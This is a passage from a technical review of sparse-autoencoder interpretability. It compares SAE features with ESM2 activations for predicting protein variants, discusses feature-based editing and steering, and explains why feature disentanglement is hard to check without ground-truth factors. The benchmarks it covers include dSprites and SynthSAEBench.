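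| Labelled variants | 8 | 24 | 96 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| ESM2 activations | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The advantage is small, and much of it comes from one protein. With 24 labels, the correlation for green fluorescent protein rose from 0.26 to 0.38, while no other data set gained more than 0.05. It is also doubtful that separation caused the gain. Tsui and colleagues used ridge regression, which does not benefit from a feature having its own dimension. The sparse autoencoder also changes the activations nonlinearly, which may have helped.

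They also edited proteins by strengthening the most predictive features and decoding the result. This produced the best variant on five of the six data sets, although a neural network estimated most of the values. On the one data set with measured values for the designed variants, the best edited protein scored 3.89, compared with 1.69 when using ESM2's activations without the sparse autoencoder. But the best of 50 random variants reached 3.61, so the maximum alone isn't very impressive. The averages showed a clearer difference, with 0.67 for edited proteins and 0.33 for random ones.

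For language models, the evidence on editing is mixed. Kantamneni et al. cite Marks et al. (2024), who found that sparse-autoencoder features helped remove bias from classifiers, and Farrell et al., who found that holding related features at fixed values was less effective than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It determines what a feature means by checking how well that feature alone predicts the labels of a collection of texts. Finding the right feature may therefore require some labels, even if editing needs no training labels.

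### Features without known factors

On dSprites, anyone can check whether a dimension stores size, because the program that drew the images recorded every size. There is no such record for the concepts in a language model, so nobody can compute MIG or DCI disentanglement for its features against the truth. The features also differ in kind from the benchmark factors, because every dSprites image has a size, but a concept such as living rooms is irrelevant to most texts. A sparse autoencoder may also have a million features, while dSprites has five factors.

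Descriptions of features can be wrong or too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected references to Italy almost perfectly, but its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature seemed to represent living rooms. It identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

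*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a sparse autoencoder can work well even if its features aren't reproducible across training runs. Locatello and colleagues had a similar problem with random seeds in their 2019 experiment, but they knew the underlying factors and could check which runs had separated them.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) addresses the lack of ground truth by generating artificial activations from known features. The best sparse autoencoder detected these features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Logistic regression trained directly on the activations reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. These results show that current sparse autoencoders recover even known features imperfectly, but they don't test learning from scarce labels, because the regression had two million labeled activations. Training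 the same probe on the true features, the learned features and the raw activations, with the same few labels each time, would show how much of the missing advantage comes from imperfect recovery.
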